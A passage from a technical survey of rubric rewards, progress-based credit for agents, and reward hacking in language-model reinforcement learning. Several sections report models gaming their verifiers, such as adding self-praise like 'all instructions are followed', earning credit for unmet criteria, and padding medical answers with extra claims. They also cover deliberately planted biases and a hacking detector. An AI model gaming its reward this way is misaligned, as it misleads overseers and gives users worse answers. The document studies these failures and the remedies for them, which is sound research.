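| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test specific instructions, and the last two test general helpfulness. The checklist was the only method that did not lower any of these scores, although its gain on IFEval was negligible. Skywork did better than the checklist on both helpfulness tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

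The checklist's advantage on specific instructions did not come from predicting human preferences better. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method picks the response people preferred, the checklist scored 80.7% on difficult conversations, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, and 71.4% on safety questions, compared with 93.0%. Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

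Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *OpenRubrics* describes a reward model that uses generated rubrics and outperforms reward models of similar size by 6.8%. Other models trained with it improved by an average of 2.9% on instruction-following and biomedical tasks.

He and colleagues compared their full method only with the starting model, so their main results do not show whether another reward would have worked as well. The model improved on their own benchmark and rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Its score barely changed on IFEval (89.9 to 90.0), whose constraints a program can check. The researchers used a different judge, o3-mini, for evaluation, so the trained model was not simply exploiting quirks of its own verifier.

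### Do developers train released models this way?

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, used rubrics to train Rubicon-preview, a model the team released publicly. The team collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both, some for a whole type of task and others for a single prompt. They trained the model on only about 5,000 examples.

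Their system does more than compute a weighted sum. Failing a critical criterion can cancel the points from all the others. Improving a quality earns less once its score is high, so a response can't make up for a dull plot with more polished sentences. When the team trained strict instruction following and creative writing together, overall performance often fell, so they trained instruction following first and added the more open-ended tasks later.

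The average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, compared with 68.1 for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The score rose by 13 points on a test of judging creative writing but fell from 83.6 to 81.7 on IFEval. Huang and colleagues report that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. Success depended on the variety, level of detail and number of the rubrics, and on the training routine and choice of data.

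Zhou and colleagues cite other developers who use rubric scores as rewards, including those behind the Kimi models and Baichuan-M2, a medical model.

### Self-praise and the criteria added to stop it

In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the verifier into giving high scores. In one example, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model added a note after most jokes on which requirements they met, then revised one joke and wrote out the whole set again, until the response broke off.

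He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be free of odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and it had to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. After training with these criteria, the model answered the teacher with five jokes and a one-line introduction. The researchers report that the problem disappeared, but they give examples rather than measured rates.

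They call this step "reward shaping", but it changes the objective. Under their all-or-nothing rule, a response that praises itself now earns 0 even if it does everything the user asked. They intended this, because users obviously want responses without self-praise and the original rubric didn't require that.

Viswanathan and colleagues had a similar problem. Their model sometimes described the response it was supposed to write instead of writing it. They added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone. This requirement had the maximum weight of 100, but because the score was a weighted average, it only lowered a bad response's score. The rule used by He and colleagues reduces that score to zero.

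After the first training runs, Huang and colleagues looked for such tricks in responses with unusually high rewards. They grouped the tricks they found and wrote a separate rubric to penalise them in later stages. They say this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had previously made further training pointless.

### Criteria as temporary hints

A rubric can also help a model find good responses. If a model never writes a response that meets an important criterion, rewarding that criterion has no effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore showed the model some of the criteria while it wrote its training responses, and gradually took the criteria away.

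Their model writes eight responses to each prompt, and each response gets a different number of hints. With a rubric of 14 criteria, the first response would see all 14, the next would see 12, and so on down to the last, which would see none. As training progresses, the method multiplies these numbers by a factor that falls from 1 to 0:

factor = 1 / (1 + exp[125 × (t − 0.2)])

Here t is the fraction of training completed. The factor is close to 1 at the start, 0.5 after a fifth of training, and about 0.002 after a quarter. The hints therefore disappear suddenly, and the model spends most of its training without them.

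The model should learn to write good responses without seeing the rubric, so the update raises or lowers the probability of each response given only the original prompt. The reward is the same rubric score throughout.

This use of a rubric is closer in purpose to reward shaping, because the hints change what the model tries while the reward stays the same. The 1999 theorem does not apply, since no one adds a potential-based reward. PIES is a closer parallel, because its advice influences a learner's choices early on and then fades to nothing. Until the hints are gone and only the rubric reward remains, the updates differ from ordinary training because some responses come from a prompt the model will not see later.

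Zhou and colleagues compared their method with training on rubric scores alone and with a method that shows the full rubric throughout training. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rubric reward only | Full rubric always shown | Hints that fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 prompts | 23.4 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| LLMEval-Med | 48.0 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 65.3 |
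| WritingBench | 45.2 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 56.1 |
| IFEval | 71.0 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 75.3 |
| IFBench | 26.8 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 31.0 |

On HealthBench, the rubric reward alone accounts for 28.6 of the 33 points gained, and the fading hints add the other 4.4. Showing the model the full rubric throughout training worked much worse than showing it no hints, probably because the model came to depend on information it would not have in the test.

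The hints helped less when the model was first trained on good examples. Zhou and colleagues trained it on responses that GPT-4.1 had written using the rubric, then continued with reinforcement learning. The HealthBench score was then 56.9 with hints and 55.5 without. For Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction training, the score was lower with hints (35.4) than without (36.5). Zhou and colleagues suggest that examples and hints serve the same purpose, since both lead the model to responses it would rarely have found by itself.

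## How are intermediate criteria used to train agents?

Most rubrics for instruction following grade one finished response. An agent may search, click, run code and edit files for dozens of turns before it finishes, so researchers have looked for criteria they can apply along the way. The methods differ most in how they credit progress when an attempt fails.

### Why long tasks starve the learner

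If a task has ten stages and the agent passes each with probability 0.8, it completes about 11% of its attempts. With 20 stages it completes about 1%, and under an outcome reward the other attempts earn nothing.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how quickly the training signal weakens as the number of stages grows. They measured the signal as the ratio of the average update's size to the random variation between updates. If the agent passes each of n stages independently with probability p, this ratio shrinks like p^(n/2) under an outcome reward, but only like 1/√n if the reward is the fraction of stages completed. With p at 0.8, going from 10 stages to 40 divides the first ratio by about 28 and the second by 2.

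Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often partial progress went unrewarded when they trained a small model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Throughout training, 39–47% of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, so they received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. Credit was also inconsistent when several attempts took the same action in the same state. At the worst point in training, over 40% of these actions got a positive advantage in some attempts and a negative one in others, depending on what the agent did later.

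### Progress as a potential

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a web agent, got stuck midway in 48% of its attempts, repeating the same few actions. The paper's training method, MiRA, therefore rewards an agent for moving from one subgoal to the next.

Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals for each task and checks which ones the agent has met. If the task is to open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the subgoals are to log in, find the list, review it and open the item. The researchers tested these subgoals on attempts by an agent they had trained. The share of subgoals completed separated successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could not replace the final check, because about 21% of the attempts that met every subgoal still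 failed, and about 40% of the successful ones had skipped at least one.

A separate network, the *potential critic*, learns to estimate progress as a number P between 0 and 1. Its training labels rise in a straight line from one subgoal to the next. If there are three subgoals and the agent meets the first two on steps 2 and 4, the label is 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. The last stretch runs to the end of the attempt, so the closing steps count as progress too. The reward for each step is then

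r′ = r + α[P(next state) − P(current state)]

This resembles potential-based shaping, but the formula has no discount factor and P does not drop to zero at the end. Without discounting, the added rewards total α[P(final state) − P(start state)]. An attempt that fails after the critic has rated it two-thirds complete still receives about 0.67α in added reward.

The paper is inconsistent about whether MiRA preserves the optimal policy. Its background section says that practical methods often give up policy invariance and that MiRA follows them. Later it says that the added reward does not bias the optimal policy, because a second network, the value critic, learns only from final success. But the separate critic does not protect the objective, because the algorithm adds the shaped reward to every attempt in the training batch and uses it to compute the advantages that train the agent.

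Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website. They report that Gemma3-12B's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but supervised training on example attempts had already raised it to 30.9%. From the same starting point, an existing method called WebRL reached 35.1%, and MiRA without its potential critic levelled off at about 35%. The intermediate reward therefore added about 8 percentage points, or 13 tasks.

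The trained agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, compared with 25% for WebRL, but it stopped in the wrong place more often, in about 31% of attempts. The researchers saw a similar rise in all their trained agents and blame it partly on the automatic judge, which often checked only that the agent had reached the right page. They also note that the method does not help an agent that cannot reach the first subgoal.

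Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, get a measure of progress without subgoals or a judge. Their agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of the picture. A crop can reveal the detail the agent needs, add nothing, or talk it out of a right answer. To find out which, the trainer makes the model answer immediately before the tool call, and again once it has seen the result and reasoned about it. A checker scores each answer 1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is no valid answer. The value of the call is

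Δ = score after the call − score before the call

A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets a reward of 2, one that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets −2, and one that leaves the result unchanged gets 0.

TACO compares Δ across a group of responses, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards, and gives the result a weight of 0.15 alongside the final-answer signal. It also controls which parts of the response receive the final-answer signal. If the call was useful, the whole response receives it. If the call changed nothing, only the reasoning before the call receives it. If the call turned a right answer into a wrong one, the penalty applies to the code and the later reasoning, and TACO turns off the Δ signal to avoid penalising the response twice.

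The paper's appendix restates the 1999 theorem and presents Δ as a difference in potential, where the potential is the checker's score. Feng and colleagues call this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because they apply the signal to whole responses within a group and because the early answer only approximates the value of a state.

TACO departs further from potential-based shaping by rewarding only the change in score from the early answer to the late one. Full shaping would also add the early answer's score on the way to the tool call and subtract the late answer's score at the end, so both scores would cancel. Suppose two policies always finish with the right answer, but one already has it before the call and the other gets it only from the crop. The one that needed the crop earns a Δ of 2 and the other earns 0. When every final answer in a group is right,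 Δ is the only signal besides a small reward for correct formatting, so training would favour the policy whose early answer is wrong.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with TACO averaged 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar agent. On five of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 72.0%. This fell to 67.5% when the trainer rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of their difference, and to 70.0% when every token shared the final-answer signal. None of these variants removes the tool reward altogether, so the reward's own contribution is unknown. Ordinary GRPO finished below TACO in the training curves, but that run lacked both of TACO's components. Almost every attempt contained just one tool call, so the method is largely untested on long tasks.

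### Milestones that divide an attempt

BEACON, the method that Wang, Yan and colleagues propose, uses milestones to decide which actions to compare with each other. A program detects a milestone from a change in the environment. In ALFWorld, a milestone may be picking up an object or finishing heating it. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it may be reaching a page closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments, signals its own subgoals. The detector, which the paper writes as Φ, returns 1 at a milestone and 0 at every other step, so it is not a potential despite the symbol.

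The milestones cut each attempt into segments. An action taken d steps before the agent reaches a milestone earns R × 0.95^d, where R is the reward for the milestone itself. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step among the attempts that reached the same milestone:

segment advantage = reward for the action − group's average reward per step

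The trainer adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final result, with equal weight.

Suppose R is 1 and two attempts reach a milestone, one in two steps and the other in four. The quick attempt earns 0.95 and 1. The slow one earns 0.86, 0.90, 0.95 and 1, which is more in total, but its average per step is lower, 0.93 against 0.98. The average for the group is 0.95. When this is subtracted from the reward at each step, the resulting advantages add up to about +0.05 for the quick attempt and about −0.10 for the slow one, so training favors the quick attempt.

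The table gives success rates, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same state across different attempts.

| Tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| ALFWorld, long | 53.5 | 79.5 | 92.9 |
| WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1 | 25.8 | 45.3 |

BEACON still led on all three benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, though usually by a smaller margin. A task counts as "long" here if its shortest solution takes more than seven actions, which is a low threshold compared with software tasks that take dozens of turns.

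Cutting attempts at real milestones matters more than simply cutting them. Success on ALFWorld was only 74.2% when attempts were cut at five random points, compared with 82.8% when the detector missed half the milestones.

The paper does not claim policy invariance, and another ablation shows that rewarding milestones does not always teach an agent to finish the task. An agent trained on segment advantages alone, without the final result, succeeded on 23.4% of ALFWorld tasks, far below ordinary GRPO. The same change gave 67.9% on WebShop, above GRPO. Moving closer to the right product on WebShop usually leads to buying it, whereas an ALFWorld agent can pick up and heat things without finishing the chore.

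If rewards do not decay with distance, the formula gives every action in a completed segment a reward of R, so the average is also R and every segment advantage is zero. The method should then behave like GRPO. It did on ALFWorld, where it scored 71.8%, but on WebShop it scored 64.1%, about 7 points above GRPO. Either the program treats unfinished segments differently from the formula, or the gap is due to chance.

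### Partial credit that survives failure

Under ordinary GRPO, correct potential-based shaping cancels out and leaves the updates unchanged. To get a signal from a group where every attempt fails, the trainer has to score some failures higher than others. Two methods from 2026 do this on purpose.

Progressive point matching, from Fu and colleagues, starts with a reference solution and breaks it into intermediate results, which the paper calls reasoning points. A measure φ counts how many of these points an attempt has reached, and each segment earns the increase:

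reward for a segment = φ(after) − φ(before)

The rewards over an attempt add up to the value of φ at its end. Fu and colleagues point out in a footnote that this matches potential-based shaping, except that a failed attempt keeps its final potential.

Counting only the points an attempt reaches would penalise originality, since an attempt that found the answer by another route might reach fewer points than one that followed the reference and then failed. The method therefore also counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so an attempt that gets the answer receives all n points, whatever its route.

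The researchers use this to prove that the optimal policies are the same as under an outcome reward, provided that at least one policy always reaches the goal. This is a strong condition, because if the model cannot learn to succeed every time, training can settle on the reliable failure described earlier, such as a policy that always reaches nine points out of ten.

The main tests used chains of puzzles and synthetic mathematics problems. In GSM-Infinite, n is roughly the number of reasoning steps between the given facts and the answer. A Gemini model judged which reference points each attempt had reached. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-1.7B after training on 400 million tokens.

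| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge checks each step's logic | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the easiest problems, crediting each segment separately did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer, but on the hardest it did about twice as well. A single score per attempt did not help on the hardest problems. Rewarding logically correct steps did worse than rewarding only the final answer at every length, perhaps because a correct step does not necessarily bring the answer closer.

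Gains on competition mathematics were smaller and less consistent. On HMMT 2025, the method raised single-attempt accuracy to 37.9%, compared with 35.4% for GRPO. On AIME 2025, it reached 53.5%, below GRPO's 56.0%.

On problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 tries, a model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens surprisingly did as well as or better than one trained with a limit of 8,000 when both were tested with a limit of 16,000. The model trained with the longer limit had learned to guess early and stop. Fu and colleagues suspect that training pushed it to finish within the limit, while the other model could never finish and so could earn only intermediate points. They leave longer agent tasks, such as coding, to future work.

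*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a program can measure progress exactly. The program first generates a complete and correct "latent world", such as the records of a retail business. It writes this world out as files, then damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating or deleting records. The agent has to turn the damaged files into a clean database. Because the program has the correct result for every stage, it can grade the agent's files after each turn without a language model.

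The progress measure Φ is a weighted sum over stages, and no stage can score higher than the stages it depends on. Suppose three stages in a row have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and raw scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.8. The last score drops to 0.5 because it depends on the middle stage, so Φ = 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.65. The reward for the whole attempt is

R = (1 if the work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

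Hu and colleagues write that keeping the final potential "deliberately changes the objective", and they give an example of the benefit. In one group of eight attempts at the retail task, two submitted incomplete databases, five ran out of room in the context window, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. An outcome reward would have given all eight a zero, but partial credit made it possible to rank them during training.

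A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, but the researchers acknowledge that a policy that always fails can still earn more on average than one that sometimes passes. A policy that always earned the full 0.25 would beat one that passed less than 20% of the time and made no progress on its other attempts. They estimate that untrained open models pass about 10% of attempts or fewer, which is below that threshold. Failures still earn much less credit than in progressive point matching. If a success counts as 1 in both methods, a failure can earn up to 0.2 here and up to 0.9 in progressive point matching with ten reasoning points. In both methods, an agent that always passes would still be optimal.

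Hu and colleagues created 1,170 such environments and used them to train several open models. Given five tries at each task, their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the computing and mathematics tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 matched that score, but they also averaged 28% on a single try, compared with 16% for the trained model.

To isolate the reward, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same environments in different ways.

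| Reward in training | Mean score | Solved, single try | Solved within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |
| Change in progress (TEV) | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 18 tasks, so the rise from 6% to 11% would mean two tasks solved instead of one. The higher mean score is better evidence that partial credit helped, although rewarding the level of progress raised it just as much. Each training step also took 9.0 GPU-hours, compared with 16.7 when only the final result was rewarded.

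### Written rubrics for agents

Nobody can generate a latent world for an open research question, so developers of research agents use written criteria, or rubrics, instead. *DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an open model that learned to search the web and write long reports with citations. The model's rubrics change during training. A language model compares reports that the agent has just written on the same question and proposes new criteria that distinguish them, drawing on what the agent found in its searches. The trainer drops criteria that no longer distinguish the reports.

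This keeps a useful spread of scores within each group, but each revision also changes the objective. The guarantee for potentials that change during training does not cover these revisions, because a finished report keeps the points it has earned.

*Agentic Rubrics* (2026) uses written criteria to choose among software patches. An agent explores a code repository and writes a checklist for the requested change. A judge scores several candidate patches against the checklist without running any tests, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The model that wrote the patches does not train on these scores.

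A study from October 2026 does train on its rubric, but for a much shorter task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work at the investment company Vanguard. They trained a small model to rewrite a user's question as a better search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, keeps important names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. A language model scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The full reward is

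R = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

where a sets the balance. The retrieval score depends on how many of the top results contain the answer and how high they rank. A program lowers it if the rewrite strays from the original wording. For example, a rewrite that keeps only 40% of the question's main words and 40% of its names and numbers has its retrieval score multiplied by 0.7.

The paper presents the method as one for fields without checkable answers, and says it needs no reference answer for each query. But the retrieval score depends on whether the results contain a known answer, and the training questions come from Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions. The experiment therefore doesn't test the rubric in the fields where it would be most needed.

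The combined reward improved Recall@3, which measures whether the top three results contain what the user needs, by up to 6% over two-valued rewards, and a related ranking measure by up to 6.7%. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a denser signal. With a two-valued reward, the eight rewrites in a group differed in score only 6.5% of the time, compared with 44% for the combined reward. All eight failed in about 18% of groups. If these figures describe the same groups, all eight succeeded in about 75%, so much of the added signal probably came from ranking rewrites that had already found the answer, rather than from near misses.

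The table compares all eight methods. Policy invariance does not apply when the rubric is the objective or when there is no training.

| Method | What the criteria apply to | Do failed attempts keep credit? | Is policy invariance claimed? | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA | Steps, through subgoals | Yes | In some passages; others disclaim it | No |
| TACO | The stretch from tool call to answer | No | Only as a soundness argument | No |
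| BEACON | Steps, grouped by milestone | Yes | No | No |
| Progressive point matching | Steps, through reasoning points | Yes | Yes, if some policy always succeeds | Under that condition |
| TEV | The state of the work after each turn | Yes, up to 0.25 | No; the change is deliberate | Only if some policy always succeeds |
| DR Tulu | The final report | Yes, for each criterion met | No | Not applicable |
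| Agentic Rubrics | The final patch | No training | No | Not applicable |
| Expert-guided rubrics | A single query rewrite | Yes, through the rubric score | No | Not applicable |

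## How do models exploit criteria, and what reduces it?

Rubric scoring assumes that the verifier judges each criterion correctly and that an answer which meets more criteria is better. Training can make either assumption false. Suppose a medical rubric asks for three warning signs and the reason each one matters. If an answer lists the signs without the reasons and the verifier credits it anyway, the verdict is wrong. If an answer gives both but also recommends a harmful dose, every verdict may be right even though the answer is bad, because the rubric has no criterion that covers the dose.

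A more accurate verifier makes fewer wrong judgments, but it cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric, because it checks only the ones listed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that almost any proxy ranks some policies wrongly. Experiments from 2026 measure how far training moves language models towards such policies, and what limits that shift.

### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

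Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in an experiment reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each field, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel took no part in training, so if the verifier's score rises and the panel's does not, the model is probably gaining from the verifier's mistakes.

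On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

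| Field and verifier | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The share can rise because the model is collecting more false credit or because real improvements are running out. Both seem to have happened in the medical run with the weak verifier. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's score kept rising.

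HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and used a different grader, showed a similar pattern. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, it was 31.6% at step 450. Larger models had the same problem. With 14 or 32 billion parameters and the weak verifier, the share of rejected medical credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

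The researchers used language models to explain and sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and found three kinds of error in similar proportions. One medical criterion illustrates all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the answer makes the comparison but leaves out the dilution, and the verifier accepts half the criterion as the whole.
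- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (34.6%): the answer says only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the verifier infers the rest.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the answer says that blood changes during pregnancy, which is the right topic but not the required claim.

The grading instructions already required the verifier to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training.

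Some of the rejections under the strong verifier may not be errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, had an F1 of 80.2, and the panel models checking it scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so by that measure it was about as accurate as they were.

### Better scores for worse answers

To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of preferences, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.)

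The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that mostly reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria, these presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for the absence of errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The pattern was clearest for disclaimers,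 where answers met 25.6% of the criteria before training and 60.4% after it.

Rubric writers produce such lists because they can name the facts a good answer should contain but cannot list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

However, the judges without a rubric had instructions that favored concise answers: they had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. They also scored factual correctness by the number of false claims rather than their share. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The trained model may therefore have become less correct mainly by saying more. A patient who acts on one of the extra false claims is still worse off, but a length penalty might be enough to fix the problem.

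The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight goes to absence criteria. This balance cannot explain the ratings given without a rubric, because neither the training nor those judges used the HealthBench criteria.

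The evidence for the mechanism is correlational, because nobody retrained the model on a rubric that gave errors more weight to see whether the answers improved. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs. The reference throughout is a panel of language models, which may miss the same errors as the verifiers.

### Planting a bias on purpose

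Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the need for a better judge by planting the fault themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on this reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessings, a fixed format, and the self-praise that He and colleagues had removed by adding criteria. Since the experimenters knew the bonus, they could subtract it from the score and see whether the rest was still improving.

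They tried each feature on two sets of training prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which hacking began and the final score on a related benchmark (IFBench for the models trained on VerInstruct).

| Training prompts | Feature with a bonus | Hacking began | Score with bonus | Score without bonus |
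|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

The model learned to exploit a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to occur in good answers. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, so ordinary learning discouraged it at first. It was the last bias the model exploited on both sets of prompts but did the most damage, and a short trial run could easily have missed it.

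This study, like that of Mahmoud and colleagues, found that the training reward can keep rising after the answers stop improving, and that the loss shows on a separate benchmark. Its results concern only wrong verdicts. The score left after subtracting the bonus is still a rubric score, so it would not reveal a gap in the rubric.

Judges without rubrics may also be open to exploitation. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the habits that earned the bonus also raised its Arena-Hard score.

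One agent searches training logs for the step where hacking began, without being told which feature earned the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined steps one at a time, missed hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

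### Making verdicts more reliable

The most direct remedy for wrong verdicts is a stronger verifier. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut undeserved credits to about a seventh. It also reduced, but did not eliminate, the damage from gaps in the rubric. Overall quality fell less than half as much in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science, as it did with the weaker verifier. Even so, when the judge had no rubric, the science model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

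The strong verifier costs substantially more to run, and it has to grade every answer the model samples in training. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller and cheaper model from the same family, may be nearly as good. Its verdicts matched the panel's 90.4% of the time in medicine and 90.8% in science, but the researchers did not use it to train a model.

Another approach leaves the judge less to decide. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. If a criterion has a checkable answer, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model never sees the correct value, so it cannot copy that value by mistake. A language model still judges the other criteria, but without the image, so that it cannot work out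 an answer that the response left out.

The researchers tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. The table shows how often the verifier gave credit it should have withheld.

| Set-up | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Verifier sees the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
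| Verifier sees the correct values | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four set-ups were right about 95% of the time on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested verifiers only on those would have seen no reason to prefer the full method. The differences are modest, but a model in training can exploit the same weakness thousands of times.

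Like Huang and colleagues' system, the method cancels the whole reward if a response clearly fails an essential criterion. This does not penalize faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

Across three training datasets, the model averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% after training on checked final answers alone. The baseline had no rubric, so this comparison does not show how much the precautions contributed. Yu and colleagues also needed several frontier models to write the rubrics and label about 18,000 examples for training the verifier. The checking program can help only where part of the task has a definite answer.

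### Knowing when to stop

If the answers get worse late in training, a developer can stop early, provided something shows when. The verifier's score is no guide, because under the weak verifier it peaked at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric in the prompt:

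gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

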